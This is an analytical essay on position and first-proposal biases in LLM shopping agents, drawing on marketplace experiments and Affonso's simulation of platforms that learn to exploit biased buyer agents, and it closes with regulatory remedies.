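In one test for order effects, Bansal and colleagues varied the places of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each place about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for building contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived had a far larger effect. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page, a summary by the same team, gives these rates:

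| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 was the least affected. When it hired contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the size of the ratio is very uncertain. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases. Claude's ratio of 14 to 1 would then be 14 purchases against one, and one more purchase from the third business would roughly halve it. A ratio of 30 would be impossible with 15 purchases, because the highest that can be calculated is 14. The effect itself is not in doubt for the models in the table,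 since an agent choosing at random would take the first proposal 12 or more times in 15 only about once in 4,000 tests. The chance of nine or more, GPT-4.1's result being nine, is about 3%.

The phrase "over quality" is a bigger problem, because the three businesses were identical and the test therefore couldn't show whether speed outweighs quality. The first business can't have won because it was better, and customers lost nothing by taking its proposal. In the skincare experiment, a famous brand won every tie but lost to clearly better products. A fast reply may also win ties but lose to clearly better offers.

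### When the first offer is good enough

Taking the first adequate offer can be sensible. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) sets out the usual rule for a shopper collecting price quotes, which is to stop when one more quote would be expected to save no more than it costs to get. Suppose restaurants charge anything between $8 and $12 for the same meal, with every price equally likely, and the best offer so far is p. The next quote is lower with probability (p − 8)/4, and if it is lower, it saves (p − 8)/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore

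(p − 8)² / 8.

Another quote is worth 50 cents to a shopper holding a $10 offer and 12.5 cents to one holding a $9 offer. If waiting costs 12.5 cents, a shopper should accept any offer of $9 or less and reject anything higher. An agent that accepts every first offer, even at $12, acts as if waiting costs at least $2.

*BEACON* (2025) summarises the classical version of this problem, in which the buyer's cut-off for accepting an offer depends only on the range of offers and the cost of searching, not on the order of the offers. A sensible buyer may therefore often take the first offer, but only because it meets the cut-off. Three identical proposals can't reveal whether an agent has such a cut-off, since either all of them would meet it or none would.

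*Magentic Marketplace* instructed its agents to find a suitable business at the lowest price, and its utility formula does not penalise waiting, so they had less reason than a hungry customer would to accept the first proposal. They knew the average total price of the items and could recognise a cheap proposal, but an agent looking for the lowest price should still have waited for the others.

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes a market in which the buyer decides which firm to check first, using its own estimates of how promising each one is. In that market, the best policy is to buy from the first firm that passes every check. This justification no longer applies when the order depends on which seller replies fastest.

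Other results from the same marketplace suggest that the agents did not ignore price altogether. When each agent received the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare and did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that ignored price should only have equalled that random choice. The agents may have asked about prices before any proposal arrived, or the way the three matches were selected may have helped them.

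The experiments with longer search results provide better evidence of harm. With 100 businesses in the results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. More options can't hurt a buyer who compares them well. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them. But the long lists may also have confused the agents about whom to contact, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

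### Later tests of first offers

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-proposal test with newer models, or with an instruction to wait until all the proposals arrive. Kireyev cites the first-proposal result as a reason to check models for position bias, but the hotels in *PriceBench* appear together in one prompt. A model that passes that check might still accept an early offer before the others arrive.

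In the simulated auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer anchored later ones, including those from the opposite side of the market, which had no need to match it. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), one seller's agent faces three buyers. In the published example, the untrained agent immediately pursued a buyer with a budget of $25.40, who had opened at $10.50, slightly above the others. It never talked to a buyer who could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good deals, the agent offered all three buyers its list price of $34.99 before choosing one. Training can apparently teach an agent to consider more than the first signal, although one example can't show how reliably.

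A more informative test of buyers would vary how much cheaper the later proposals are, to find the saving at which an agent stops taking the first. This would measure in money how much agents value a fast reply, as the headphone experiments did for endorsements. Researchers should also vary the delay and tell some agents that more proposals are coming.

### A platform and its sellers learn the same weakness

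If buyers reliably favour certain positions or badges, other parties can profit from it. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Felipe Affonso simulates a shopping platform, six sellers and a buyer agent. The buyer is a formula, and the platform and sellers are simple learning programs, so none of them is a language model. Each program keeps a running estimate of each action's profit, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another.

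The platform decides how much the sellers' bids count in the ranking, who gets a badge and whether to add a decoy. The sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to AI buyers. The platform earns money only when a seller that has bid makes the sale. None of them communicate, and none know the buyer's formula, which for product i is

U_i = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + B_i.

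The logit choice rule turns these utilities into choices. B_i is the sum of the biases:

| Feature | Added utility |
| --- | --- |
| One of the top three places | 0.90 |
| First place, in addition | 0.40 |
| Last place | 0.15 |
| Platform's badge | 1.20 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 |
| Decoy that favours the product | 0.40 |
| Tailored description, per level (up to three) | up to 0.50 |

Affonso measures consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Surplus averages 0.303 in the fair market, where the platform ranks by quality and the sellers neither bid nor tailor their descriptions. It falls 37.1%, to 0.191, when the platform and sellers both learn.

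The platform's learning causes most of the harm to consumers, who lost 27.0% when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, consumers gained 9.6%, because better products earned more per sale and their sellers had more reason to promote them. Affonso calls the joint outcome collusion, even though there is no agreement between the participants, because the loss is larger than these two effects combined.

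The loss was 29.4% with only the position effects switched on and 22.1% with only the badge. The decoy alone made practically no difference.

### What the 37% depends on

The position strengths come from studies of older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 on the mock shopping page, but the weight on price does not match those studies. First place adds 1.30 in total and each unit of price takes away 0.30, so the simulated buyer would pay 1.30 / 0.30 = 4.3 more for a product in first place. The products cost between 0.32 and 0.49, so first place is worth roughly ten times the price of the product. On the mock page, the top row was worth 17% to 113% of the price.

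Quality also has little effect on the buyer's choices. The best of the six products has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32. Without any biases, their utilities are −0.012 and −0.066, a difference of only 0.054. Affonso puts the range of quality and price at about 0.15, but the higher prices of the better products cancel part of it.

If the worst product is listed first and the best fourth, with no badges or other tricks, the odds of choosing the worst over the best are exp(1.30 − 0.054), or about 3.5 to 1. The worst product therefore gets 78% of the choices that go to either of the two. The table gives the same calculation with weaker position effects, and with ten times the weight on both quality and price. With the higher weights, first place is worth about as much as the price of a typical product, which is close to the value of the top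 row for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Utility of first place | Published weights | Ten times the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.30 | 78% | 68% |
| 0.65 | 64% | 53% |
| 0 | 49% | 37% |

Even with no position effect, the published weights make the choice nearly a coin toss between the best product and the worst.

This changes the meaning of the 37.1%. The fair market is not one with an unbiased buyer. It has the same biased buyer, and the platform uses the biases to the consumer's advantage by giving first place and the badge to the best product. Putting that arrangement into the formula gives a surplus of 0.304, almost exactly the published 0.303. The same calculation for weaker biases, combined with Affonso's published losses, gives the other rows here:

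| Buyer's biases | Surplus in the fair market | Surplus after both sides learn | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed | 0.303 | 0.191 | 37.1% |
| Half as strong | 0.221 | 0.170 | 23.4% |
| None | 0.140 | 0.141 | −0.5% |

Removing the biases eliminates the loss but leaves consumers with less than they get from the biased buyer when it is exploited. The unbiased buyer picks the best product 17% of the time, about as often as random choice would (16.7%). A real agent that is good at comparing products would do much better, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how much consumers would gain from less biased agents.

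One of Affonso's many checks on the result is meant to test a buyer that cares more about quality, but it reduces all the biases instead of raising the weight on quality. Affonso treats the two changes as equivalent. They differ under the logit rule, because a buyer whose utilities are all small chooses more randomly, while a buyer with a large weight on quality chooses better products.

The simulation still supports the more modest conclusion that, if buyers follow the platform's ranking, consumers depend heavily on what the platform ranks by. It also shows that a platform can discover by trial and error that selling its ranking is profitable. When the ranking was fixed at various mixtures of quality and bids, the sellers' learning helped consumers as long as bids made up no more than two thirds of the mixture. When only bids counted, the sellers' learning left consumers 69.2% worse off.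 The simulation included no mixture between those two, so the point at which the harm begins is unknown.

### When many buyers use the same model

Human shoppers have different habits, which partly cancel out across a market. If millions of people use the same model, its habits shape demand across the market. Based on estimates for eight identical products on the mock shopping page, the seller in the top left corner would get about 37% of sales if everyone used GPT-4.1, but about 21% if shoppers were evenly divided among GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A mix of models therefore gives the other sellers some protection, provided the models' biases differ in direction.

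Affonso also mixed buyers with biases of different strengths. Consumers lost 28.1% even when three quarters of the buyers had biases half as strong as the rest. All the buyers favoured the same places, so the result is weak evidence about a market shared by models with different preferences.

The gains in the simulation go mainly to the platform and the weakest sellers. The platform's profit rises from zero to 0.027 per sale. The worst seller's profit rises from 0.015 to 0.050, while the best seller's falls from 0.206 to 0.121. The sellers as a group lose 21.5%. Part of that loss comes from the model's design, in which half of every winning bid goes to nobody. Sellers in the model also can't cut their prices or improve their products, and customers can't leave for another shop. In a real market, these responses could limit the damage.

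A first-proposal bias would favor businesses that can answer instantly. A restaurant with an automated agent would beat one whose owner checks messages between orders. Businesses that are equally fast would have a reason to spend money on becoming faster still, which does nothing for the customer. How much they would spend depends on whether buyers ever wait for a better price, which the test with three identical businesses could not show.

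A model that many buyers use can also shift demand through preferences that are not errors. Kireyev found that, given the same 3,600 pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Eleven of the 23 models that passed the position check preferred all five big hotel chains to otherwise similar independent hotels, and seven still did after controlling for neighbourhood. Independent hotels would lose bookings if one of those seven became the usual travel agent, whether or not the chains deserve the preference.

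Two models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than two from different companies. A regulator therefore can't judge how similar the AI buyers in a market are by counting the companies that make them.

### Rules for markets with biased buyers

Most remedies aimed specifically at biased buyer agents are researchers' proposals, and no regulator or large shopping platform appears to have adopted one. Affonso argues that competition law is poorly suited to the problem because it targets agreements or tacit coordination between firms, and here each firm is responding to the same buyer. He suggests making platforms liable for designs that exploit agents, requiring agents to pass a test for resistance to bias, and disclosing when an agent sees something different from what a person would. A more drastic option is to stop one company from running all three of the shop,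 the ranking and the shopping agent.

Testing is the easiest of these to start with, since researchers already know how to shuffle the listings on a page and count a model's choices, though each new version of a model would need its own certificate. Liability is harder to apply because a platform can have good reasons to sell prominent places, and someone would have to show that a ranking harmed buyers more than an ordinary advert does.

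Asking people to approve purchases prevents only part of the loss. In the simulation, consumers who overrode the agent 10% of the time still lost 33.7%, and those who overrode it half the time lost 15.1%. The simulation favors human review because it assumes that a person who overrides the agent always picks the best product.

To counter first-proposal bias, a marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together in random order. Sellers would then gain nothing by replying faster. Some position bias might remain, but it was small for the leading models when they chose from search results. Bansal and colleagues did not test this design, though they stress that small changes to a market's rules can change the outcome considerably.

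Simulations of such rules need checking before anyone bases policy on them. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), buyer and seller agents negotiated hotel bookings under two protective rules. Sellers could not ask about the buyer's budget or urgency, and could not force optional extras into the basic price. At first the rules seemed to raise total welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units with three sizes of Qwen2.5. But the agents under the rules had also used a different offer format and a better procedure for choosing extras than the agents without them. When both groups used the same format and procedure, the effects were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and only the −13.9 was clearly different from zero.

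Zhu and Chang also replaced the seller with a program that always maximised its profit. With the two rules in place, buyers gained 44.0 units and sellers lost 68.5, because the rules prevented some trades that would have benefited both sides. With a seller programmed to force unwanted extras on buyers, buyers still gained 44.0 under the same rules, but sellers lost only 25.3. A regulator who measured only the buyers' gain could not distinguish these two markets.
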